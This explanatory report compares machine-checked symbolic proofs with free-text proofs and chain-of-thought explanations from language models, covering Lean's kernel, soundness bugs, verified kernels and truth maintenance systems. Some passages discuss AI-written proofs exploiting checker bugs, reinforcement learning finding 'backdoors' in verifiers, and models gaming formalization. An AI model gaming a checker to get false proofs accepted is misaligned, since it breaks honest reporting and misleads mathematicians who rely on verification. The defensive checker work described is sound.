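# Checkable symbolic proofs and free-text proofs as ways of making language-model reasoning transparent

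## Proofs, checkers and three questions about an answer

A proof is an argument that a conclusion follows from stated starting points. An AI system can accompany its answer with a proof in a formal language, which a separate program checks step by step. Or a language model can write an argument in ordinary prose that a reader may find convincing. Both look like the reasoning behind the answer, but how much they reveal depends on the kind of proof and on what the user wants to know.

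Mathematicians faced the same choice long before language models. Harrison (2008), in *Formal Proof*, defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of permitted steps, so that a mechanical process can verify it. Ordinary proofs, Harrison writes, depend on their power to persuade individual mathematicians, and the standard for accepting them is a vague consensus. That consensus can be wrong. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions of any map distinct) for a decade before the flaw was found. Hales (2008), in a second article titled *Formal Proof*, explains that traditional proofs leave out routine steps and assume a great deal of background, while a formal proof includes every step and never appeals to intuition. A formal proof of any nontrivial theorem therefore has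 far too many steps to check by hand. The first program that could check mathematical proofs in general, N. G. de Bruijn's Automath, dates from 1968.

### A small example

Six statements are enough to show both kinds of proof at work.

| Label | In English | In a formal language |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Anne is a nurse. | nurse(Anne) |
| F2 | Anne has a newborn. | newborn(Anne) |
| F3 | Anne is tall. | tall(Anne) |
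| R1 | Nurses work nights. | nurse(x) → nights(x) |
| R2 | Anyone who works nights is tired. | nights(x) → tired(x) |
| R3 | Anyone with a newborn is tired. | newborn(x) → tired(x) |

The question is whether Anne is tired. In the right-hand column, x stands for any person and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The right-hand column translates the middle one from ordinary language into a formal language. Both the process of translating and its result are called *formalization*. F1 to F3 are facts and R1 to R3 are rules. A proof can use any of them as a *premise*, which is a fact, rule or axiom that the proof uses without proving it.

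Researchers have tested language models on small worlds like this one. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated thousands of them in simple English for *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. In one, Bob is big, big people are rough and rough people are green, so Bob is green.

Only one kind of inference is needed for Anne. Given a rule "if x is A, then x is B" and the fact that Anne is A, conclude that Anne is B. It yields two separate proofs. One goes through her job (F1, R1, R2):

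1. nurse(Anne): premise F1
2. nurse(x) → nights(x): premise R1
3. nights(Anne): from lines 1 and 2
4. nights(x) → tired(x): premise R2
5. tired(Anne): from lines 3 and 4

The other goes through the baby (F2, R3):

1. newborn(Anne): premise F2
2. newborn(x) → tired(x): premise R3
3. tired(Anne): from lines 1 and 2

Each is a *symbolic proof*, a list of steps in a formal language, each either a premise or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier steps. "Rule" has two senses here. R1 is a claim about nurses, which someone who knows the hospital could dispute. Line 3 of either proof follows by a rule of logic that applies equally well to statements about bridges or tax.

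A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a symbolic proof without having to trust its source, whether that is a logician, a search program or a language model. A checker for Anne's world would need only a few dozen lines of code. It would confirm that each line of the proof is either a premise or follows from the form of two earlier lines. A "proof" that went straight from tall(Anne) to tired(Anne) would fail at its second line, because no rule has tallness as its condition.

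A language model asked the same question might write this:

> Yes, Anne is tired. She is a nurse, so she works nights, and with a newborn at home she has little chance of catching up on sleep during the day.

This is a *free-text proof*, an argument in ordinary language, with or without formulas, that no program has checked step by step. It reads well and gets the answer right, but it departs from the six statements in ways that are easy to miss. It omits R2 and R3, the only rules that mention tiredness, so the reader has to supply them. It adds the remark about sleeping during the day. It also joins the job and the baby into a single argument, as though each needed the other. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anne would not be tired if she had no child, although by R1 and R2 the job alone makes her tired.

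The free-text answer can still be good, and most people would prefer it to five numbered lines. But a checker cannot process it until someone formalizes it, and that person would have to decide what role the remark about daytime sleep plays in the argument.

### Valid arguments and true premises

Logicians call an argument *valid* if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. Validity concerns only the connection between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, and a checker given those two premises would have no grounds to reject it.

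Suppose Anne's ward has moved its nurses to day shifts, so R1 is now false. The proof through her job is still valid, and a checker will still accept it because it has no access to the ward's rota. Anne may well be tired anyway, because of the baby. This illustrates the other half of the point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a fault in one argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false.

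In computer science, a *sound checker* accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the stated premises, whether or not those premises are true. Philosophers use "sound" differently, for a valid argument whose premises are also true.

Translating English into formulas can also change its meaning. People say "Nurses work nights" knowing that some nurses don't. The formula nurse(x) → nights(x) allows no exceptions, so even this short formalization is stronger than the English. A worse one might reverse R2 and state that everyone who is tired works nights. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, studied language models that do this translation themselves, which is called *autoformalization*, and then write proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking symbolic proofs. Kim and colleagues treat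 the validity of the proof and the quality of the translation as independent properties, so a valid proof can rest on premises that misstate the original text. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) makes the same point about Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that does the final checking. The kernel checks the proof, but not whether the statement proved is the one the author intended.

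Both papers use "faithful" for a translation that keeps the meaning of the original, but the word has an older and quite different use for explanations. From here on, this report uses *accurate* for translations that preserve meaning and *faithful* only for explanations.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of that older use. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the system reached its answer. The paragraph about Anne is highly plausible, but readers can't tell from it whether it is faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

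An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which one component makes the decision and a second, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces text to accompany it. This training makes the text resemble a good human explanation but doesn't ensure that it matches the decision. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasons. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would act on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

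Jacovi and Goldberg reject having people rate how faithful explanations are, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Such ratings can only measure plausibility. They are equally wary of testing whether explanations help users do better. In their invented example, a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights don't show how the model reached any of its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is faithful in every detail, since explanations simplify, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a yes or no.

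Language models make the problem sharper because many write out intermediate steps before answering. This *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, tends to improve the answers and often reads like a proof. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that it may correspond to a valid proof, but that this does not make it the computation the model performed. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem at a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The board matters because it is all that carries over from one interval to the next. But it need not show every calculation, and the person may be using abbreviations that mean something else to an outsider, so a visitor who read it as an ordinary explanation could misunderstand it.

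The situation is better for a program that answers questions about Anne only by applying R1 to R3, because its list of steps can be a log of what it did. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want that tested, because they see interpretability by design as a claim that needs checking like any other.

### Three questions

Someone who receives an answer with a proof attached can therefore ask three things about it:

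1. Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
2. Which premises does it rest on?
3. Is this how the system reached its answer?

People want the first question answered when an argument is too long or technical for them to check, or when there are too many arguments to read. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Checking the remaining 719 line by line is a great deal of work for a small number of specialists. When a manuscript comes with a symbolic proof, a checker can do the line-by-line checking for them.

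Knowing a proof's premises matters when someone doubts one of them or the world changes. If Anne leaves nursing, the proof through her job loses its first line, but the proof through the baby still holds, so there is no reason to withdraw the conclusion. If the conclusion rested only on the baby, her change of job would not affect it. F3 can be dropped without any effect because neither proof uses Anne's height. In free text, even careful authors can easily leave out premises by accident. Hales gives the example of the first proposition in Euclid's *Elements*, the construction of an equilateral triangle. The argument convinced generations of readers, although it assumes that two circles cross, which none of Euclid's axioms guarantees.

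The third question is whether the proof shows how the system reached its answer. Knowing this is useful mostly for predicting the system's answers in other cases. Suppose a model has learned to answer "tired" whenever a description contains the word "newborn", and gives the proof based on Anne's job because proofs of that form were common in its training. The answer is right, the proof is valid and its premises are all on the list. Then someone asks whether Ben, a nurse with no children, is tired. Anyone who took the proof as an account of how the model works would expect it to say yes, but it would get the answer wrong. Sun (2026) makes the general point in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that in high-stakes work such as fact-checking, people want to know how a model derived its answer so that they can decide whether, and how far, to rely on it.

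A good result on one of these questions can be mistaken for a good result on another. In *PROVER*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the same kind of small English worlds that Clark and colleagues used, and had it produce with each answer a proof in the form of a graph linking the facts and rules used. When a question has several correct proofs, as Anne's does, the model gets full credit for matching any one of them. This is a sensible way to score whether the proof is correct, but it doesn't show which of the possible proofs, if any, led the model to its answer. The model's design gives some reason to doubt that the proof it produces led to the answer. One part of the model predicts true or false, while two others pick the facts and rules and the links between them. All three work from the same internal representation of the text, but the part that answers does not take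 the finished proof as input.

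## How a checker works and what its acceptance guarantees

A checker for Anne's world takes the list of premises, the statement to prove and the proposed proof. It goes through the proof from the top and handles each line according to the reason beside it.

- For "premise F1", it finds the entry labelled F1 in the list and compares it with the line, symbol by symbol.
- For "from lines 1 and 2", it confirms that both lines come earlier in the proof. One must be a rule of the form A(x) → B(x), and the other must be A(c) for some particular person c. The checker substitutes c for x in the rule and compares the right-hand side, B(c), with the line.
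- If the reason has any other form, or a comparison fails, it stops and rejects the proof.

After the last line it makes one more comparison, between that line and the statement to prove, so a correct proof of the wrong statement fails too. The proof through Anne's job passes like this:

| Line | Reason | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. nurse(Anne) | premise F1 | Looks up F1 and finds nurse(Anne), a match |
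| 2. nurse(x) → nights(x) | premise R1 | Looks up R1, a match |
| 3. nights(Anne) | lines 1 and 2 | Substitutes Anne for x in line 2, confirms that the left side is now line 1, and gets nights(Anne) on the right, a match |
| 4. nights(x) → tired(x) | premise R2 | Looks up R2, a match |
| 5. tired(Anne) | lines 3 and 4 | Substitutes Anne for x in line 4, confirms that the left side is now line 3, and gets tired(Anne) on the right, a match |
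| End | | Compares line 5 with the statement to prove, tired(Anne), and accepts |

The checker never has to choose a rule or search for a step, because the proof already specifies them. It also doesn't use the meaning of "nurse". Consistently replacing every word with its own nonsense word would not change the result.

The checker rejects the argument "Anne is tall, so she is tired" because no rule links being tall to being tired, even though the conclusion follows from the six statements in other ways. If its author added the rule tall(x) → tired(x) and labelled it R3, the checker would reject it because R3 is about newborns. Labelling it R4 would also fail because the list has no R4. The argument can be accepted only if the missing rule is added to the premises, where any reader can see it and object.

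### What acceptance guarantees

Logicians have a compact notation for what the user gains. Let Γ be the premises, φ the conclusion and π the proof. Γ ⊢ φ means that the rules of the logic lead from Γ to φ. Γ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in every possible situation in which all of Γ is true. The guarantee is then a chain of two implications:

the checker accepts π as a proof of φ from Γ ⟹ Γ ⊢ φ ⟹ Γ ⊨ φ

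The first implication depends on the program, and holds if the code matches its description. The second depends on the logic and is called the *soundness of the logic*. It has a short proof for Anne's world. In any situation where all six statements are true, every premise line of the proof is true. Any other line B(c) comes from two earlier lines, A(c) and A(x) → B(x). If those are true, B(c) is also true, because a rule that holds for everyone holds for c. So there can be no first false line, which means that every line is true, however long the proof is.

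This guarantee applies to the user's particular question. If a language model answers 99 out of 100 such questions correctly, the user still doesn't know whether this answer is correct. An accepted proof π shows that the answer follows from the premises, even if π came from a model that is usually wrong.

Rejection does not guarantee that φ is false. A different proof of φ may be valid, as with Anne's height, or φ may be true for reasons that the premises leave out. For example, Anne presumably breathes, but this does not follow from the six statements. Showing that φ is false requires a proof of its negation.

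Running out of time also doesn't show whether a statement follows from the premises. In first-order logic, which has the words "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", every statement that follows from the premises has a proof, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1929, and a systematic search will eventually find it. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognise in every case that a statement does not follow. However long a search has run without a result, it may be about to succeed or may never end.

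### Why checking can be easier than finding

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) generalises this division of labour. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y. A certifying program also returns a *certificate* w, which is data that lets a simple checker confirm that y is the right answer for x. One example is the problem of colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If this is possible, the colouring itself is the certificate. If not, the program can return a loop with an odd number of links, which proves that no such colouring exists because the colours would have to alternate around the loop, and that is impossible with an odd number of links. The user can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it. If a bug makes the program return a wrong answer, the check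 will fail.

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. A *solver* is a program that decides whether a formula can be satisfied or follows from others. In the simplest case, it looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the whole formula true. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers avoid trying them all, but the search can still take days. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, a checker only has to put in the values and read through the formula once.

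An unsatisfiable formula needs another kind of certificate, because no single assignment can show that all the others fail. One option is a *resolution proof*, which uses a single rule: from "A or p" and "B or not p", conclude "A or B". Whichever way p turns out, one of A and B must hold. Resolution can also show that Anne is tired. The method is to assume that she isn't and derive a contradiction:

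1. nurse
2. not nurse, or nights
3. not nights, or tired
4. not tired (the assumption)
5. nights: from lines 1 and 2
6. tired: from lines 3 and 5
7. a clause with nothing in it: from lines 4 and 6

Lines 1 to 3 are the premises applied to Anne. A clause is true when at least one of its options is true, so a clause without options cannot be true. Lines 1 to 4 therefore cannot all be true, and Anne is tired whenever the premises are true. A solver that has searched through millions of dead ends can omit them and output only the steps that lead to the contradiction.

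Checking can still take a lot of computation, however, because some proofs are very long. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proofs of some simple unsatisfiable formulas, which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing, grow exponentially with n. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. Every satisfiable formula has a short certificate, but nobody has found a proof system that gives every unsatisfiable formula one, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

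### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. One of their test problems was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 391 and 299 it is 23, and the numbers −3 and 4 can serve as the proof. The verifier checks that 23 divides both inputs and that −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23. Any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides the left side of that equation, so it must divide 23 and cannot be larger than 23.

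Suppose the model answers 1 instead. It now needs whole numbers a and b with 391a + 299b = 1. The left side is always a multiple of 23, so no such numbers exist, and more training would not help the model find them.

*Soundness* is a property of the verifier. It means that no model can get a wrong answer accepted on any input. In the general theory, the verifier may also ask the model randomly chosen questions, in which case soundness allows a small, known probability of error. *Success on average* is a property of the model. It means that on inputs from a given source, the model produces a right answer and an acceptable proof with at least some probability, say 90%. Training affects only success on average. Amit and colleagues trained models on examples of accepted proofs and with rewards for acceptance, and the models succeeded much more often when the examples included the intermediate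 steps of the calculation. If a user then asks about numbers unlike those in training, the model may fail to prove its answers much more often, but the verifier will still not accept wrong ones.

All this assumes a verifier that encodes what counts as a right answer. Arithmetic has one, but for most questions people ask a language model, someone would first have to write it.

### Lean's kernel

Lean applies the same principle to a much richer logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this logic as a form of *type theory*, which Bertrand Russell introduced to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In type theory, describing such a set is a grammatical error. Hales explains that mathematicians used to set theory lose nothing by the change, because results translate in both directions, although translating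 back into set theory requires extra axioms about very large sets.

Every expression in Lean has a type, in the way that 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The proof through Anne's job becomes a single expression:

R2 Anne (R1 Anne F1)

The inner part applies R1 to Anne and to the fact that she is a nurse, which gives a proof that she works nights. R2 turns that into a proof that she is tired. The kernel works out the type of the whole expression from the inside out and compares the result with the statement to prove. This is essentially the earlier algorithm, but the intermediate conclusions are no longer written down, so the kernel recomputes them.

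According to the logic blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), kernels in practice check evidence that a derivation exists instead of the full derivation. Lean's kernel can also calculate, so a proof that 12 × 12 = 144 doesn't have to spell out the multiplication. This makes proofs shorter, but the kernel has to do more, which creates more places for mistakes in it.

People rarely write proof expressions by hand. They use *tactics*, which are commands such as "argue by induction", and a large body of software turns these into an expression for the kernel. That software can have bugs, and the language model that chooses the tactics can make mistakes, but the kernel should reject a faulty expression. This is why Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells audiences that they "only need to trust the small kernel."

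What a user sees on screen depends on more than the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's editor putting blue check marks, the usual sign of a proved theorem, beside a nonsensical proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's rules, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

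### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

For most of Lean's history, the people who wrote proofs worked slowly and wanted them to be right. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, which its AI had written in 11 days. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so people have to rely far more than before on the claim that Lean has checked it.

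The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out what to ask before relying on such a claim:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in ordinary mathematical language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it get through only by exploiting a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard wrote the post with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in mind. About 45% of them came with Lean code, though not the three that OpenAI withdrew. When the post appeared on 12 November, nobody had yet checked many of the others against all four questions, but Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

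The first question needs a reader who understands both versions of the statement. The second can be hard to answer when the proof is very large. Compiling a Lean project means running the tactics and passing the results to the kernel. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he downloaded the code and put it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that protects the rest of the computer. This was a sensible precaution, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files. The computer soon ran out of memory, which was not evidence about whether the proof was correct or Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't judge the proof until the code compiled, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it did compile.

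Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. An author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, or assume the hard part as a new axiom. Imported code can change what the symbols in the theorem mean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, written to trick the user or the system, and it places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

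The manual recommends a tool called comparator for these. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Then, outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, it has the kernel check the data again and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

The manual's caution makes sense even if models are not scheming, because developers train models on mathematics by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and an exploit that gets a bad proof accepted would earn the same reward. De Moura's slides quote the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning "is just so good at finding these backdoors". So far this worry is hypothetical. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone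 had asked it to. Breitner develops checkers for Lean and would be well placed to notice.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question had become a practical one that summer. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a purported disproof, produced with the help of AI. It did not disprove the conjecture, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs.

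*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains how both the kernel and nanoda accepted the false proof. When the kernel processed a certain kind of complicated definition, it failed to check one part. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had an unrelated gap. The false proof put a faulty expression in the part the kernel did not check, in a form that the older nanoda accepted. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the gap, but the version that accepted the proof was a week out of date. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

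Such a bug can affect more than one conjecture. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False", the statement that is never true. In Lean's logic, as in most others, everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone with a proof of False can prove any statement and its negation. In the earlier chain, the first implication had failed but the second still held. De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

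Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. They also made the kernel stricter about the definitions involved, added the exploit to a public collection of tests for checkers, and set the online version of comparator to run nanoda by default, with daily updates.

*Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), a release note from 22 July, describes another bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of False. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect people who used comparator. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, which the developers also fixed. According to de Moura, nanoda caught every one of them.

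### Is a second checker worth having?

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares the two ways proof assistants protect their trusted core. In Lean, the tactics build a complete proof expression, which a checker then examines. In the other design, which goes back to a system called LCF, "theorem" is a protected type of data. Any part of the program can create a theorem only by calling one of a few trusted functions, each of which carries out one rule of logic. A theorem's existence inside the program is therefore evidence that every step was legitimate, so the program can discard the steps as it goes.

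Paulson argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this makes it unnecessary to store proofs as *proof objects*, which take up a great deal of memory. Their supposed benefit is that a second program can check them, but Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed to catch one.

Paulson also complains that systems with proof objects tend to build complicated kinds of definition into the kernel. The Collatz bug arose in such a part of the kernel. Isabelle and its relatives construct those definitions from a few basic principles. The construction is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction.

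De Moura's case for Lean's design rests on isolating the kernel from other software. Someone trying to pass off a false proof can bypass the ordinary software by tampering with stored files or the computer's memory. A kernel that runs in its own process and receives the proof as data can still reject it, whatever happened earlier. De Moura also interprets the Collatz episode differently, arguing that the false proof got through only because of two distinct bugs in two programs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

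The bug hunt supports de Moura's view of the value of a second checker. Two days after Paulson wrote on 30 July, de Moura published an account of mistakes that the kernel missed and nanoda caught. These were found by a deliberate search, not through a false theorem that someone had believed, so they don't quite supply the historical case that Paulson found missing. But they show that the two programs often fail in different places, which is the reason for having two. This benefit depends on the checkers being developed separately. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had closely followed the official code for that part.

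Paulson has the stronger argument about size. The kernel failed in its most complicated part, and Lean's developers have since begun work to simplify it. The memory problem is also real. De Moura acknowledges that current external checkers cannot handle the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

Adding more checkers lowers the risk that all of them share a gap, but it cannot show that any one of them is free of gaps. Breitner wanted a checker whose acceptance would be conclusive, and first tried to build one that certified its own work. For each step in checking a Lean proof, it would also produce a justification in a simpler system based on set theory. This applied McConnell and colleagues' idea to the checker itself. Every proof that passed would have a separate justification, although the program would not be proved correct in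 general. After some weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up.

The alternative was to prove once and for all that the checker never accepts a bad proof. Lean's developers announced con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 15 October 2026). It is the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and has a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. No interpretation can make False true, so con-leche will never accept a proof of False. The verified kernel is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds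 with eight threads.

Several assumptions remain. The consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through, but only if this particular proof triggered it. Finally, the theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the computer runs the output of Lean's compiler, which may also have bugs.

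To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved in Lean that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result, con-ron, depends on a different compiler, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers. Lean now comes with the kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

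Their first major test came five weeks later. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses Buzzard's questions in order. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, because it was part of Mathlib before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside contributors, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

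Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for more than 160 years. The communities certified the Lean proof the day after its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs one set of these checks. The checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes to check the proof.

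## How rule systems show which premises a conclusion depends on

When a checker accepts a proof, the user learns that the conclusion follows from the listed premises, but not which of them it needs. A real hospital's records would contain thousands of facts as irrelevant as Anne's height. Drawing the proof as a tree separates the premises it uses from the rest. The conclusion goes at the top, and under each derived statement come the statements it follows from:

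```
tired(Anne)
├── R2: nights(x) → tired(x)
└── nights(Anne)
    ├── R1: nurse(x) → nights(x)
    └── F1: nurse(Anne)
```

The branches end at F1, R1 and R2. These are the *leaves*, the statements the proof uses without deriving. They are sufficient for the conclusion, because the proof would still pass if someone deleted every other premise.

The premises at the leaves of a proof may not be necessary for its conclusion. In a logic with the word "and", a proof might establish that Anne is tired and tall and then drop "and tall", which adds F3 to the leaves unnecessarily. More importantly, another proof may reach the same conclusion from other leaves, as the one through the baby does.

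A *support* is a set of premises that is sufficient for the conclusion and has no member to spare, so that removing any one of them leaves too little. It is "smallest" only in that sense, and a conclusion can have supports of different sizes. "Anne is tired" has two, {F1, R1, R2} and {F2, R3}. Together they determine what happens when premises disappear:

| Deleted | Supports left intact | Does "Anne is tired" still follow? |
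|---|---|---|
| F1 | {F2, R3} | Yes |
| F2 | {F1, R1, R2} | Yes |
| R1 and R2 | {F2, R3} | Yes |
| F1 and F2 | none | No |
| R2 and R3 | none | No |

Removing the conclusion requires deleting at least one premise from each support, which can be done with any of 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. No single premise is necessary, because none belongs to both supports. "Anne works nights" is more fragile because its only support is {F1, R1}, so deleting either premise removes it. Someone who has seen only the proof through Anne's job can't see any of this, however carefully a checker has gone over that proof.

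### Labels that list every support

In the 1970s, AI researchers began building *truth maintenance systems* for programs whose premises change while they reason. In such a program, a problem solver draws inferences, and the truth maintenance system records each one as a *justification*, a note that one statement follows from certain others. Jon Doyle's early system marked every statement as believed or not believed under the current premises. To find out what would hold without F1, the program had to remove it from the premises and work out the marks again.

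De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, attached a *label* to each statement instead, listing the sets of assumptions from which it follows. An assumption here is any premise that someone might later withdraw. Rules can be included by adding an extra assumption to each inference, standing for the rule it uses. The labels for Anne then build up as follows:

1. nurse(Anne) starts with the label {F1}, and newborn(Anne) with {F2}.
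2. The problem solver reports that nurse(Anne) and R1 give nights(Anne). The system merges the sets behind the two ingredients, and nights(Anne) gets {F1, R1}.
3. nights(Anne) and R2 give tired(Anne), which gets {F1, R1, R2}.
4. newborn(Anne) and R3 also give tired(Anne). This is a separate route, so the system adds {F2, R3} to the label as a second entry.

The final label of tired(Anne) consists of its two supports, each of which is a set of premises. To find out whether the conclusion still holds after a premise is deleted, the program only checks whether at least one of these sets is still complete, without running any rule again.

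Suppose someone now finds Anne's name on the night rota and records a new fact, F4, that Anne works nights. The system adds {F4} to the label of nights(Anne). Because that label has changed, the system also updates the labels of statements derived from it, adding {F4, R2} to the label of tired(Anne), and continues until no more labels change. Deleting both F1 and F2 would no longer remove the conclusion tired(Anne).

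When a statement follows from several others that each have several supports, the system has to try every combination. De Kleer gives an example with five assumptions, A to E. The equation x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The program also knows that A, B and E contradict each other. It now infers that y = 0:

| Set for x + y = 1 | Set for x = 1 | Merged set | Does it go in the label? |
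|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Yes |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | No, it includes the contradictory A, B and E |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | No, {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Yes |

De Kleer requires every label to be *sound* (the statement follows from each listed set), *consistent* (no listed set leads to a contradiction), *minimal* (no listed set contains another) and *complete* (any consistent set of assumptions that yields the statement contains a listed set). A label is complete only relative to the justifications the problem solver has reported. If it has not reported a justification linking newborns to tiredness, the label will omit {F2, R3}.

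Because everything follows from a contradiction, earlier systems accepted only consistent premises. De Kleer's system can keep contradictory assumptions on file because it tracks which assumptions each conclusion depends on. It records the contradictory set as a *nogood* and removes from the labels only the sets that contain it. These records can also help find faults. De Kleer had worked on a program that diagnosed electronic circuits by assuming that every component worked and predicting the voltages. When a prediction contradicted a measurement, the assumptions behind the contradiction identified a set of components, at least one of which had to be faulty.

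### Provenance polynomials

Database researchers wanted similar information about query results. They usually attached to each result the set of database entries that had contributed to it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) shows that these sets can leave out how a result depends on its entries. In the paper's example, two results have the same set of contributing entries, r and s, but the first can come from s alone and the second from r alone. If r turns out to be unreliable, only the first result still holds, which can't be determined from the sets because they are identical.

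Their solution gives each entry a variable and combines the variables by ordinary algebra. A product means that a derivation uses the entries together. A sum means that there are alternative derivations. In general, the polynomial for a result is

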